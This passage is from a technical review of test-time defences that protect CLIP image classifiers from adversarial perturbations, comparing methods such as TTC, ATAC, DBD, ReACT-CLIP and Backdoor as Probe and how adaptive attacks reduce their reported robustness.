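Using ViT-B/16 with separate text and image prompts, TAPT averaged 53.8 per cent accuracy over the 11 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 17.2 per cent for APT. Its average clean accuracy was 10.4 points higher than APT's, and clean accuracy on EuroSAT rose from 17.2 to 48.3 per cent. When the text and image encoders shared prompts, though, clean accuracy on EuroSAT was only 16.7 per cent. Neither *TAPT* nor *R-TPT* tests the other's method.

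The alignment terms treat a difference from ImageNet's statistics as a sign of attack. A clean but unusual image can also differ from those statistics, and TAPT may then remove information that identifies its class.

TAPT also has to reset its prompts after each image. Resetting them only every 32 images raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 49.9 to 51.6 per cent but lowered the average on the ten other datasets from 47.9 to 44.5. Without resets, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent on ImageNet and 3.8 on the others.

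### Following the direction in which the copies move

Two other methods correct the image's embedding directly. Both use the common direction in which an attacked image's embedding moves when the image is altered in different ways, a direction that clean images don't show. A plausible reason for this common direction is that each alteration undoes part of the attack, which moves the embedding partway back towards the clean one.

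ATAC (augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction), by Su and Balogh, uses five copies: a mirror image and four rotations. DBD (directional-bias-guided defence), by Liu and colleagues, makes 31 copies using crops, blurring, compression, noise and other changes, then keeps the 16 with the most confident predictions. Let $f_0$ be the embedding of the incoming image and $f_1,\dots,f_k$ those of the copies. The average movement and its consistency are

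$$\bar d=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-f_0),\qquad S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i-f_0,\;\bar d\,\big).$$

If $S$ is high, the defence treats the image as attacked and replaces its embedding with

$$\hat f=f_0+\lambda\,\bar d.$$

DBD uses $\lambda=2.5$ when $S$ is above 0.8, and otherwise uses the average of the copies, which is the same as $\lambda=1$. ATAC uses $\lambda=7$ when $S$ is above 0.85, and otherwise leaves the embedding unchanged. (ATAC's printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would move the embedding away from the copies. This is probably a misprint.)

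For an invented example in two dimensions, let the prompt for "cat" be (1, 0) and the prompt for "dog" be (0, 1). An attack on a picture of a cat has moved its embedding to (0.28, 0.96), so CLIP answers "dog". The defender makes two copies:

| Embedding | Cat coordinate | Dog coordinate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 0.28 | 0.96 | dog |
| Copy 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | dog |
| Copy 2 | 0.44 | 0.90 | dog |
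| Average of the copies | 0.52 | 0.85 | dog |
| Corrected with $\lambda=2.5$ | 0.88 | 0.69 | cat |

Both copies are still misclassified, so no weighted average of them could give the right answer. But their movements, (0.32, −0.16) and (0.16, −0.06), are nearly parallel, so $S$ is close to 1. The average movement is (0.24, −0.11), and moving 2.5 times as far in that direction reaches the cat side.

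A clean cat picture might be at (0.80, 0.60), with copies at (0.86, 0.51) and (0.73, 0.68). The copies have moved in almost opposite directions, so $S$ is close to zero. DBD uses the copies' average, about (0.80, 0.60), so the answer stays "cat".

Su and Balogh compared ATAC with other defences on the 13 datasets, using ViT-B/32 and PGD-10 at 4/255:

| Method | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
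| Undefended CLIP | 62.6 | 0.1 |
| TTE | 63.0 | 8.6 |
| TTC | 58.7 | 19.7 |
| R-TPT | 60.4 | 33.1 |
| ATAC | 60.2 | 80.9 |

DBD's figures are higher still. On ten datasets with ViT-B/16 and 100-step PGD at 4/255, it averaged 93.8 per cent on attacked images and 67.8 on clean ones, close to undefended CLIP's 67.9. With ViT-B/32, it reached 91.3 per cent on attacked images and 64.1 on clean ones.

The shift produces most of DBD's robustness. Across 15 datasets and three attack settings, replacing the embedding with the average of the copies gave only 34.8 per cent robust accuracy. Shifting every image's embedding 2.5 times as far gave 92.1 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 61.5 to 58.9 per cent. Adding the threshold brought clean accuracy back to 61.2 per cent, with robust accuracy at 91.7 per cent.

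Both methods classify attacked images far more accurately than clean ones, which they couldn't do if they only restored the clean embedding. As with CSR, the likely explanation is that the perturbation carries information about the correct label. Su and Balogh found that ATAC is much less accurate against attacks that reveal less about the label.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the label by giving the attacker CLIP's predictions on the clean images instead of the correct classes. On six datasets with ViT-B/16, DBD then scored 66.8 per cent under attack, just below CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5, while R-TPT scored 51.3. DBD therefore still seems to recover CLIP's original answer in most cases, but it no longer corrects CLIP's mistakes.

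DBD's estimated direction had an average cosine similarity of between 0.94 and 0.96 with the true direction from the attacked embedding to the clean one on five datasets. This supports the geometric explanation, at least for attacks that don't take DBD into account.

An embedding correction can fail because the altered copies of an attacked image may not move back towards its clean position, or because those of a clean image may move together for some other reason. Liu and colleagues' ablation suggests that the second problem is real. When they altered images only by reducing the number of brightness levels, and shifted every image, average clean accuracy fell from 60.6 to 24.1 per cent. Using many kinds of alteration makes it less likely that a clean image's copies will move together by accident.

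### Learning a correction within a few directions

T-VSS (test-time visual subspace steering) needs no threshold for deciding whether an image has been attacked. It encodes 64 views and records how far each lies from the incoming image's embedding. A singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for 90 per cent of the squared movement. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, T-VSS adds the same correction to every view:

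$$\tilde f_i=\frac{f_i+Va}{\|f_i+Va\|_2}.$$

It sets the coefficients $a$ in one optimisation step that lowers the views' entropy, then averages the views' predictions. Both calculations use reliability weights like those in R-TPT.

Jang and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images support the idea of a common direction. With ViT-B/16, an average of 8.6 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the movement on clean images, compared with only 1.5 on attacked ones.

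With ViT-B/16, T-VSS averaged 60.4 per cent clean accuracy on the eight datasets and 45.8 per cent robust accuracy against 100-step PGD at 4/255. R-TPT averaged 61.1 per cent clean and 39.9 per cent robust accuracy. The gain in robust accuracy was largest on cars, where T-VSS scored 54.5 per cent and R-TPT 34.7. With the larger ViT-L/14, T-VSS averaged 68.1 per cent clean and 53.8 per cent robust accuracy.

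The choice of directions matters. When the team replaced them with the same number of random ones, robust accuracy with ViT-B/16 fell to 38.2 per cent, about the same as with no correction (38.4). The correction therefore adds about seven points to the accuracy of the weighted average of views alone.

DBD's robust accuracy is about twice that of T-VSS under the same kind of attack, although its average covers two more datasets. On cars alone, DBD scored 93.4 per cent. The difference probably comes from how the two methods use the common direction. DBD moves a long way along it, on the assumption that it leads back to the correct class, whereas T-VSS takes only one entropy step. That step raised the embedding's cosine similarity to its clean position only from 0.347 to 0.374. T-VSS also treats a more confident prediction as a better one, so it can strengthen an error when most of the reliable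 views favour the wrong class.

Methods that depend on altered copies of an image tend to lose clean accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images. With ViT-B/16, R-TPT lowered accuracy from 42.2 to 34.7 per cent and T-VSS lowered it to 34.8, while in a separate test DBD lowered it from 55.7 to 44.9. Cropping a satellite image may remove the pattern of fields or roads that identifies the land use, whereas a cropped photo of a dog usually still shows a dog.

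### Moving towards a blank prompt

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defends CLIP by purification, which means moving an input towards the region where clean examples are common. Earlier purification methods changed the pixels, often with a slow image generator. CLIPure changes the embedding instead, and it makes no altered copies of the input.

The team derives a lower bound on purification risk, a measure of how much the attack and its attempted reversal differ:

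$$R\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log p(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2^2\big]\,\sigma^2\Delta t-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,p_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise and $\Delta t$ is a short time interval. The bound is lower when the probability changes smoothly and when attacked and clean examples are easy to tell apart. On 512 ImageNet images, the KL term was several orders of magnitude larger for CLIP's embeddings than for pixels. That makes the embedding space look promising, but a low lower bound doesn't guarantee that the risk is low.

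CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 to estimate how typical an embedding is. The simpler CLIPure-Cos instead uses the embedding's similarity to a blank prompt, "a photo of a.", and adjusts the embedding in several steps to increase that similarity. It assumes that attacks move embeddings away from the blank prompt.

It is hard to see how CLIPure-Cos could recover the right class. If $u$ is the image embedding and $b$ the blank prompt's embedding, every step stays in the plane that contains them both. The final embedding is therefore a combination $Au+Bb$, and the score for a class with text embedding $t_k$ is proportional to

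$$A\,(u\cdot t_k)+B\,(b\cdot t_k).$$

The similarity $b\cdot t_k$ depends on the class name, not the image. With small steps, $A$ and $B$ are both positive, so the correct class can overtake the wrong one only if its prompt is more similar to the blank prompt than the wrong class's prompt is. This is true for only some pairs of classes.

Yet the reported results are strong. On ImageNet, CLIPure-Cos scored 76.3 per cent on clean images and 72.6 on images attacked with two of AutoAttack's methods at 4/255, while CLIPure-Diff scored 73.1 and 65.0. Undefended CLIP scored 74.9 per cent on clean images, which suggests that the encoder was ViT-L/14. On 13 other datasets at 4/255, CLIPure-Cos's average robust accuracy was more than double that of the best adversarially fine-tuned encoder.

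These attacks targeted CLIPure itself, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks were not genuinely adaptive. The software did not track how the purification steps depended on the image, so the attacker received misleading gradients. Much of the measured robustness may therefore come from attacks failing to find a harmful perturbation rather than from CLIPure repairing the embeddings.

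## Whether a defence can leave clean images alone

A test-time defence's gate can greatly affect how much clean accuracy it preserves. In *Beyond False Stability*, an undefended CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B correctly classified an average of 76.1 per cent of clean images across eight datasets. Clean accuracy fell to 21.3 per cent when TTC ran without its gate and counterattacked every image, and to 61.7 per cent with the gate on.

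If a defence changes only the images that its gate flags as attacked, CLIP gives its usual answers for all the others, so clean accuracy can't fall by more than the share of clean images flagged. This limit doesn't apply to TTC, which leaves random noise in an image even after its gate has halted the counterattack.

### TTC's threshold

TTC counterattacks an image when its drift ratio under noise is below 0.2. Raising this threshold corrects more attacked images but also alters more clean ones. Xing and colleagues varied it on the usual 16 datasets, using ViT-B/32 and PGD-10 at 1/255:

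| Threshold | Average clean (%) | Average attacked (%) | CIFAR10, attacked (%) | StanfordCars, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.63 | 4.56 | 2.07 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 61.46 | 18.14 | 2.15 | 16.78 |
| 0.15 | 61.00 | 31.84 | 7.62 | 30.33 |
| 0.2 | 59.75 | 39.17 | 28.75 | 33.01 |
| 0.3 | 54.18 | 43.89 | 50.10 | 33.44 |
| 0.4 | 47.75 | 44.52 | 52.36 | 33.48 |

At a threshold of 0.05, TTC rarely counterattacks, and clean accuracy is almost the same as with noise alone. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy by about 5 points but lowers clean accuracy by 12 points.

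Which threshold is best depends on how many of the incoming images attackers have altered. If that share is $q$, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}}+q\,A_{\text{robust}}.$$

By this measure, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 helps overall if attackers have altered more than about 8 per cent of the images. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 helps only above 69 per cent. *Beyond False Stability* chooses its threshold by the plain average of clean and robust accuracy, which is equivalent to assuming that attackers alter half of all images. Most users probably face far fewer attacks, although a mistake caused by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary one.

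The best threshold also differs between datasets. On CIFAR10, TTC's clean accuracy at a threshold of 0.2 is the same as with noise alone, so the gate flags few clean images, if any. A higher threshold would have made CLIP much more robust on this dataset. On StanfordCars, robust accuracy has almost levelled off by 0.15, and at 0.2 the counterattacks lower clean accuracy by 4 points.

### Losses that the average hides

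At its default settings, TTC lowers average clean accuracy by only 1.76 points. The results for single datasets vary much more:

| Dataset | Undefended (%) | Noise alone (%) | TTC, two steps (%) | TTC, five steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69 | 59.34 | 49.39 | 34.00 |
| OxfordPets | 87.44 | 87.41 | 83.35 | 64.70 |
| SUN397 | 58.50 | 59.69 | 55.13 | 46.68 |
| StanfordCars | 52.02 | 52.14 | 48.16 | 41.52 |
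| CIFAR10 | 85.12 | 81.18 | 81.18 | 81.18 |
| EuroSAT | 42.59 | 53.24 | 53.24 | 53.24 |
| Average of all 16 | 61.51 | 61.61 | 59.75 | 55.99 |

The changes on CIFAR10 and EuroSAT come from the noise, while the loss on ImageNet comes almost entirely from counterattacks on clean images. Without EuroSAT, the average loss with two steps would be about 2.6 points.

The five-step setting is for larger attack budgets. A defender usually doesn't know the budget, and Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps when it is unknown.

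TTC reduced clean accuracy more on ViT-B/16 than on ViT-B/32. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang and colleagues reran it on ViT-B/16 with its original settings, and average clean accuracy fell from 63.6 to 55.0 per cent. Accuracy fell from 63.9 to 40.9 per cent on ImageNet and from 84.8 to 57.5 per cent on Food101, where Xing and colleagues had measured a loss of 1.7 points with ViT-B/32. Part of the difference must come from the set-up, because Wang and colleagues measured a loss of 7.7 points on Food101 with ViT-B/32. The rest may be because ViT-B/16's embeddings move less under the same noise, which would put more clean images below the threshold of 0.2. In *TTP*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) also found that the accuracy of TTC's gate varies widely between datasets and encoders.

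Averages can also obscure large losses on individual datasets when a defence has no gate. In Wang and colleagues' test, R-TPT's average clean accuracy was close to undefended CLIP's because gains on ImageNet and other datasets offset drops from 42.9 to 29.6 per cent on EuroSAT and from 59.6 to 51.8 per cent on CIFAR100.

### Probing with stronger noise

TTC's gate relies on false stability, which appears only under weak noise. *Beyond False Stability* proposes a gate that uses strong noise, because the embeddings of attacked images then move further than those of clean ones. The paper's explanation, which resembles the plateau conjecture, is that strong noise pushes an attacked image's embedding out of a small, fragile region.

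The paper's gate adds noise of up to 24/255 to a copy of the image and measures how far the embedding moves. If the distance is more than 0.85, the defence runs. Otherwise CLIP classifies the original image. Replacing TTC's gate with this one raised clean accuracy from 61.7 to 73.2 per cent on the eight datasets. Accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255 hardly changed, going from 69.7 to 69.6 per cent. The new gate flagged fewer than 10 per cent of clean images, compared with more than 25 per cent for TTC's.

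The gate also helped a defence called AOM, which averages the embeddings of several noisy copies of an image and moves the image's embedding towards and past that average. At AOM's strongest setting, the gate raised clean accuracy from 55.2 to 72.9 per cent and lowered robust accuracy from 73.9 to 72.6 per cent.

The researchers chose the noise level and threshold on the same eight datasets, which favours their gate. The gate also brought gains on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it, where TTC's plain average of clean and robust accuracy rose from 56.1 to 66.2 per cent. The gate doesn't work on FARE or ΔCLIP, because clean and attacked images move by similar amounts in adversarially trained encoders.

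In *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, Brahma and Biswas measure an image's drift under both weak and strong noise. Their gate flags the image if the drift grows sharply, in relative terms, between the two levels. Their defence, Defend-CLIP, then applies a correction like AOM's. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points over 15 datasets, but by 11.5 on EuroSAT, 11.2 on Food101 and 6.4 on OxfordPets. With the same encoder, TTC had gained accuracy on EuroSAT and lost little on Food101, so a dataset that loses little or no accuracy under one defence can lose much more under another.

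Brahma and Biswas found a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on every dataset as they moved the threshold. The scores of clean and attacked images overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

### Choosing a correction for each image

A gate decides whether to correct an image, but a fixed correction can still be too weak for a strong attack or too strong for a weak one. Malik and colleagues designed ReACT-CLIP to set the strength separately for each image. It adds weak and strong Gaussian noise to the image, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05, and measures how far the embedding moves each time. If those distances are $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$, the relative increase and the strength of the correction are

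$$r=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma=0.03+0.042\,r.$$

ReACT-CLIP then adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to ten copies of the image, averages their embeddings, and moves the image's embedding toward that average by twice the distance between them. For example, an image with distances of 0.2 and 0.3 has $r=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.051$. An image with distances of 0.1 and 0.3 has $r=2$ and $\sigma=0.114$, so it gets a stronger correction.

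Weakly attacked images often have values of $r$ close to those of clean ones, so the gate adds a second signal, $J$. It measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change when the image is slightly moved, blurred, recoloured and given a little noise. ReACT-CLIP corrects the image if $r+J$ is at least 0.7.

With $r$ alone and a threshold of 0.35, the gate left 74.2 per cent of clean images untouched and caught 85.2 per cent of attacks at 1/255. Adding $J$ raised these figures to 95.4 and 93.2 per cent. Both gates caught more than 99 per cent of attacks at 4/255 and above.

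Malik and colleagues compared several defences on 12 datasets with ViT-B/32 and PGD-10, using attacks that ignore the defence:

| Method | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| TTC | 62.57 | 32.35 | 23.31 | 9.74 | 5.52 |
| MAC | 66.14 | 23.72 | 33.29 | 18.98 | 8.75 |
| AOM | 50.60 | 55.86 | 49.62 | 30.83 | 13.33 |
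| Defend-CLIP | 62.70 | 47.42 | 46.85 | 28.14 | 10.64 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38 | 58.47 | 61.04 | 59.92 | 59.83 |

AOM and Defend-CLIP used the same correction here, but only Defend-CLIP had a gate. The gate raised clean accuracy by 12 points but lowered robust accuracy at 1/255 by 8 points because it missed some attacks. MAC had the highest clean accuracy of the defences and the lowest robust accuracy at 1/255, which suggests that its gate misses many weak attacks.

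ReACT-CLIP's robustness at large attack budgets comes mainly from adjusting the correction. With the gate unchanged, replacing Defend-CLIP's fixed noise level with an adjustable one and moving the embedding further raised accuracy at 16/255 from 10.6 to 60.5 per cent. Adding the second signal then raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points and accuracy at 1/255 by 4.7 points.

Malik and colleagues attacked only images that CLIP already classified correctly, so no defence could fix CLIP's ordinary mistakes by using label information in a perturbation.

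ReACT-CLIP is also less sensitive to its threshold than TTC is. With thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, clean accuracy varied only from 64.5 to 66.2 per cent, and robust accuracy at 1/255 from 59.6 to 55.3 per cent. The team fitted the formula for $\sigma$ on a single dataset, Caltech256. On ImageNet and its shifted versions, ReACT-CLIP's clean accuracy was 45.8 per cent, almost five points below that of the prompt-tuning method SS-TPT.

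### Adding a border

Li and colleagues' test-time padding (TTP) detects attacked images without adding noise. It adds a border to the image and compares the embeddings before and after. If their cosine similarity is above 0.8, CLIP classifies the original image. Otherwise, TTP makes several altered copies and adjusts their borders in one gradient step to make CLIP's predictions more confident. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings are close to the bordered image's and far from the attacked image's.

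The border changes an attacked image's embedding much more than a clean one's. According to Li and colleagues, this is because an attack draws the encoder's attention away from the object, and the border partly brings it back.

On eight datasets with ViT-B/32, TTP lowered average clean accuracy from 57.4 to 57.1 per cent, and by at most 0.5 points on any one dataset. Under 100-step PGD at 4/255, TTP raised accuracy from 0.0 to 39.7 per cent, compared with 6.8 for TTC and 35.3 for R-TPT. Averaging predictions over altered copies of every image, with no gate, gave 50.1 per cent clean accuracy, so the gate seems to account for most of TTP's advantage on clean images.

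### Planting a signal inside the encoder

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes certain inputs trigger a response chosen in advance. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but Wang and colleagues' defence, Backdoor as Probe, uses one to detect attacks. They build it as follows:

1. Run 1,000 ImageNet images through CLIP's image encoder, along with attacked versions, and record the inputs to one weight matrix in layer 6.
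2. Find the average shift that the attacks cause in these inputs. Keep only the part along directions that clean images hardly use, and call the result $t$.
3. Choose a direction $y$ for the matrix's output that clean images also hardly use.
4. Replace the matrix $W$ with a version that adds $y$ to the output whenever the input contains $t$.

The new matrix is

$$W'=W+\frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|_2^2}.$$

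If an input $h$ is at right angles to $t$, the added term is zero and the output doesn't change. An attack usually gives $h$ a component along $t$, which produces a response along $y$. With the default lengths of 5 for $t$ and 40 for $y$, the response is eight times as large as that component. The gate flags an image when the total output along $y$ reaches 1.93.

For flagged images, the defence takes two steps away from the current embedding, much as TTC does. A third step moves the layer's activations towards those typical of clean images.

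With ViT-B/16 on the usual 16 datasets, Backdoor as Probe raised accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255 from 1.0 to 52.3 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 63.6 to 61.1 per cent. The largest clean losses were 6.4 points on StanfordCars and 5.5 on OxfordPets.

Strictly speaking, this is not a frozen-weight defence, because the edit changes the encoder for every image, including those that the gate passes. The gate may not need the edit. Its score is

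$$\hat y^{\top}Wh+8\,\hat t^{\top}h,$$

where $\hat y$ and $\hat t$ are $y$ and $t$ scaled to length 1. A defender could compute both terms from the original encoder's activations and leave $W$ alone. The edit might still help with the correction, which also uses the edited encoder.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5 per cent of clean ImageNet images in a calibration set would exceed it. Undefended CLIP classified 63.9 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly, so flagging a random 5 per cent of them and getting every one wrong would lower accuracy by 3.2 points. Accuracy actually fell by 3.6 points. The difference may arise because the gate flags more test images than intended, or mostly ones that CLIP gets right, or because the edit changes some answers by itself.

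### Unfamiliar images and unknown attacks

TTP provides the best evidence that one threshold can suit many datasets. Its threshold of 0.8 worked on all eight datasets and with three encoders, but the attacks in that comparison had a budget of 4/255. Weaker attacks are harder to detect, as Malik and colleagues' results at 1/255 show.

The threshold in Backdoor as Probe transfers less well. With ViT-B/32, clean accuracy on StanfordCars fell from 59.9 to 47.3 per cent. Flagging 5 per cent of the images could not cause a loss that large, so either the gate flags a much larger share of clean images on StanfordCars than on ImageNet, or the edit causes much of the loss.

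A larger attack budget makes detection easier but correction harder. When the attacker ignored the defence, ReACT-CLIP handled both at budgets up to 32/255, twice the largest used to fit its formula. Backdoor as Probe was less consistent. At 4/255, its accuracy on pets, flowers, dishes and cars averaged 43.1 per cent under PGD but 17.4 per cent under AutoAttack.

A user who has some clean images from the intended task could use those instead of ImageNet to set the threshold. This needs no labels or attacked images. Choosing the value that 5 per cent of the images exceed would keep false alarms near 5 per cent for images of the same kind. But the user still wouldn't know how many attacks the gate misses, and would have to set the threshold again if the kind of image changed.

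## Whether the robustness holds against an attacker who knows the defence

Attacks on an adversarially fine-tuned encoder target the whole defence, but researchers usually evaluate a test-time defence by computing the attack on CLIP without the defence, then applying the defence to the attacked images. *Beyond False Stability* follows this protocol and notes that the work on TTC, AOM and R-TPT did too.

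The two tests assume different threat models, meaning different accounts of what the attacker knows and can change. Let $F$ be bare CLIP and $G$ be CLIP with its defence. The usual test looks for a perturbation $\delta_F$ that raises the loss of $F$, then counts the images for which

$$G(x+\delta_F)=y.$$

Worst-case robust accuracy counts only the images that meet a stricter condition:

$$G(x+\delta)=y\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

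The worst-case figure can't be higher than the usual one, because $\delta_F$ is one of the perturbations the worst case covers. For a fine-tuned encoder, $F$ and $G$ are the same network, so the usual test searches directly for the worst case. For a test-time defence, $F$ and $G$ differ, so the usual test measures how well an attack on $F$ works against $G$.

### Earlier test-time defences

This problem is older than the test-time defences for CLIP. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine defences for ordinary image classifiers. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about a defence except the outcomes of its random choices. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 8/255 in all but one case. Five of the nine results were:

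| Defence | Original figure (%) | Re-measured (%) | Same classifier without the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| AID-purifier | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

All nine original figures were too high, and four were more than twice the re-measured value. Five of the defences ran on classifiers that were already robust. None of the five made its classifier more robust, and four reduced its robustness by 1.0 to 5.5 points.

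The usual test, which uses attacks computed on the classifier alone, can mislead. In such a test, Hedge Defense raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 45.0 to 54.1 per cent, but it raised it only to 45.2 per cent when the attacks also took the defence into account.

The Anti-adversary defence makes a classifier more confident in its current answer, which shouldn't change the answer. Croce and colleagues argue that it only seemed to help because high confidence almost everywhere leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. An attack that used only the predicted labels was equally successful with and without the defence.

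The other four classifiers, like undefended CLIP, had little or no robustness of their own. With their defences, they reached between 3.7 and 33.7 per cent. These results suggest that a test-time defence can give an unprotected model some real robustness, but probably much less than its developers report.

### Adaptive attacks on CLIP's defences

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) similarly finds that six recent test-time defences for CLIP fail under basic adaptive attacks and that their developers substantially overestimated their robustness. It attributes the failure to a shared assumption that defences can use some measurement to separate clean images from attacked ones, and so decide whether to keep or change CLIP's answer. Its attack, CLIP-MAD, targets that assumption and markedly reduces robustness across 13 datasets.

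The assumption is fragile because researchers observed these differences in images from attackers who weren't trying to hide them. Ordinary PGD raises CLIP's loss without controlling how far an embedding moves under noise, or whether altered copies of the image all move the same way. An attacker who knows which measurement matters can search for a perturbation that fools CLIP and also looks clean by that measure. No defence in this group includes a proof that such perturbations don't exist.

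Su and Balogh tested adaptive attacks on TTC and on their own method, ATAC, using ViT-B/32 and a budget of 4/255. They tried two strategies against each defence, one meant to avoid triggering the correction and the other meant to make it fail. For TTC, they used the second strategy as proposed by Xing and colleagues in their paper.

The table gives averages over six datasets, with the more damaging strategy in the last column. It also includes the encoders that Xing and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet at 4/255, for which ordinary PGD already exposes the whole defence. (The averages come from the paper's results for each dataset, because some of its printed averages don't match them.)

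| Defence | Clean (%) | Attack ignores the defence (%) | Attack takes the defence into account (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.5 | | 6.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1 | | 7.6 |
| FARE | 43.8 | | 3.3 |
| TTC | 54.7 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| ATAC | 57.3 | 79.7 | 7.7 |

In the usual comparison, ATAC looks ten times as robust as the best of these fine-tuned encoders. When the attacker knows the defence it is attacking, ATAC and PMG-AFT are about equally robust. ATAC's clean accuracy is still 23 points higher than PMG-AFT's.

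All the adaptive results are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that Su and Balogh used 240 images per dataset, so a difference of one percentage point means little. The adaptive attacks took only ten steps, and longer ones might do more damage. TTC also had a smaller counterattack budget in the adaptive test than in the ordinary one, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

The fine-tuned encoders in this table are also weak examples of their kind, because they are small and were trained on a narrow dataset. In other tests at 4/255, where the attacker knew the whole defence, a larger FARE encoder averaged 32.4 per cent and ΔCLIP averaged 54.2 per cent. Neither TTC nor ATAC comes close to these averages against an attacker who knows the defence, though the datasets differ.

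Su and Balogh's adaptive attack on ATAC took about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 seconds for TTC. They present the longer time as an advantage of ATAC, but it would hardly deter anyone who wants to fool a particular system.

Their results also complicate the diagnosis in *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*. ATAC kept 24.6 per cent accuracy against the strategy that avoids triggering its correction, but only 7.7 per cent against the one that makes the correction fail, so a better gate alone would not have made it robust. Su and Balogh think avoiding the correction is harder because raising CLIP's loss tends to make the altered copies move in the same direction, which triggers the correction.

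Wang and colleagues tested Backdoor as Probe with an adaptive attack that tried to fool the edited encoder while keeping the detector's response low. On ImageNet at 1/255, the attack reduced accuracy from 39.6 to 27.2 per cent. Putting more weight on keeping the detector's response low weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 34.7 per cent.

The attack didn't account for the correction step, which was the easier target in ATAC. It also used only one dataset, ten steps and the smallest perturbation budget in common use. An attack on the complete defence could therefore push accuracy well below 27.2 per cent.

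### Random settings

A defender can also choose some settings at random for each image, so that even an attacker who knows the method can't predict exactly what it will do. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) tested this idea on language models that accept images. The defence smooths the image slightly, then shifts, rotates or rescales it by a random amount.

Attacks on these models depend on how the image's pixels line up with the encoder's patches, which are 14 pixels wide in LLaVA. In one example, shifting an attacked image by three pixels corrected LLaVA's answer, but shifting it by 14 pixels, which preserves the alignment, did not. Across whole datasets, shifts of one or two patch widths also helped much less than most other shifts.

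An attack prepared for one shift was most effective when the defence used the same shift, and usually weaker otherwise. But an attacker can prepare for many random settings at once. On the TextVQA questions, this partly overcame the defence, and covering more settings generally lowered accuracy further. Accuracy still stayed above the undefended model's at both 2/255 and 4/255, so randomness seems to preserve some protection, although covering more settings might reduce it further. Chen and colleagues didn't run this adaptive test on CLIP as a classifier.

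### Stronger attacks that ignore the defence

Attackers can also do better than ten-step PGD without knowing anything about the defence. Wang and colleagues compared PGD with a version of AutoAttack at 4/255, using ViT-B/16. On six general datasets, including ImageNet and CIFAR10, the average accuracies were:

| Defence | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 79.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
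| TTC | 73.3 | 14.7 | 0.6 |
| ET3 | 72.9 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Anti-adversary | 76.2 | 22.6 | 2.7 |
| Smoothing filter | 78.6 | 37.4 | 30.8 |
| R-TPT | 78.5 | 36.2 | 28.4 |
| Backdoor as Probe | 76.9 | 57.2 | 35.3 |

TTC, ET3 and Anti-adversary, which follow CLIP's gradients to find a correction, lost almost all their robustness. The smoothing filter and R-TPT, which mostly rely on altering the image in fixed or random ways, kept about four fifths of theirs. A plausible reason is that smoothing or cropping disrupts a finely tuned pattern however long the attacker worked on it, whereas the result of a gradient search depends on the attacked image it starts from.

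Wang and colleagues used only one part of AutoAttack, which pushes images towards chosen wrong classes, and ran it for 50 steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the extra steps or the targeting of chosen classes lowered accuracy.

Papers proposing newer defences make similar criticisms of older ones. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* calls TTC fragile under strong attacks, and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* says existing test-time methods aren't robust enough against such attacks.

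Croce's team, which includes two of AutoAttack's developers, warns that AutoAttack can also be a poor test of defences that adapt at test time. By default, it returns the original image when the classifier already misclassifies it or when the attack fails, so if the underlying classifier is robust, most of the returned images are clean. In one of the team's tests, a defence had 60.9 per cent accuracy against AutoAttack images computed on the underlying classifier, but 52.2 per cent against a simpler attack that also kept its unsuccessful perturbations.

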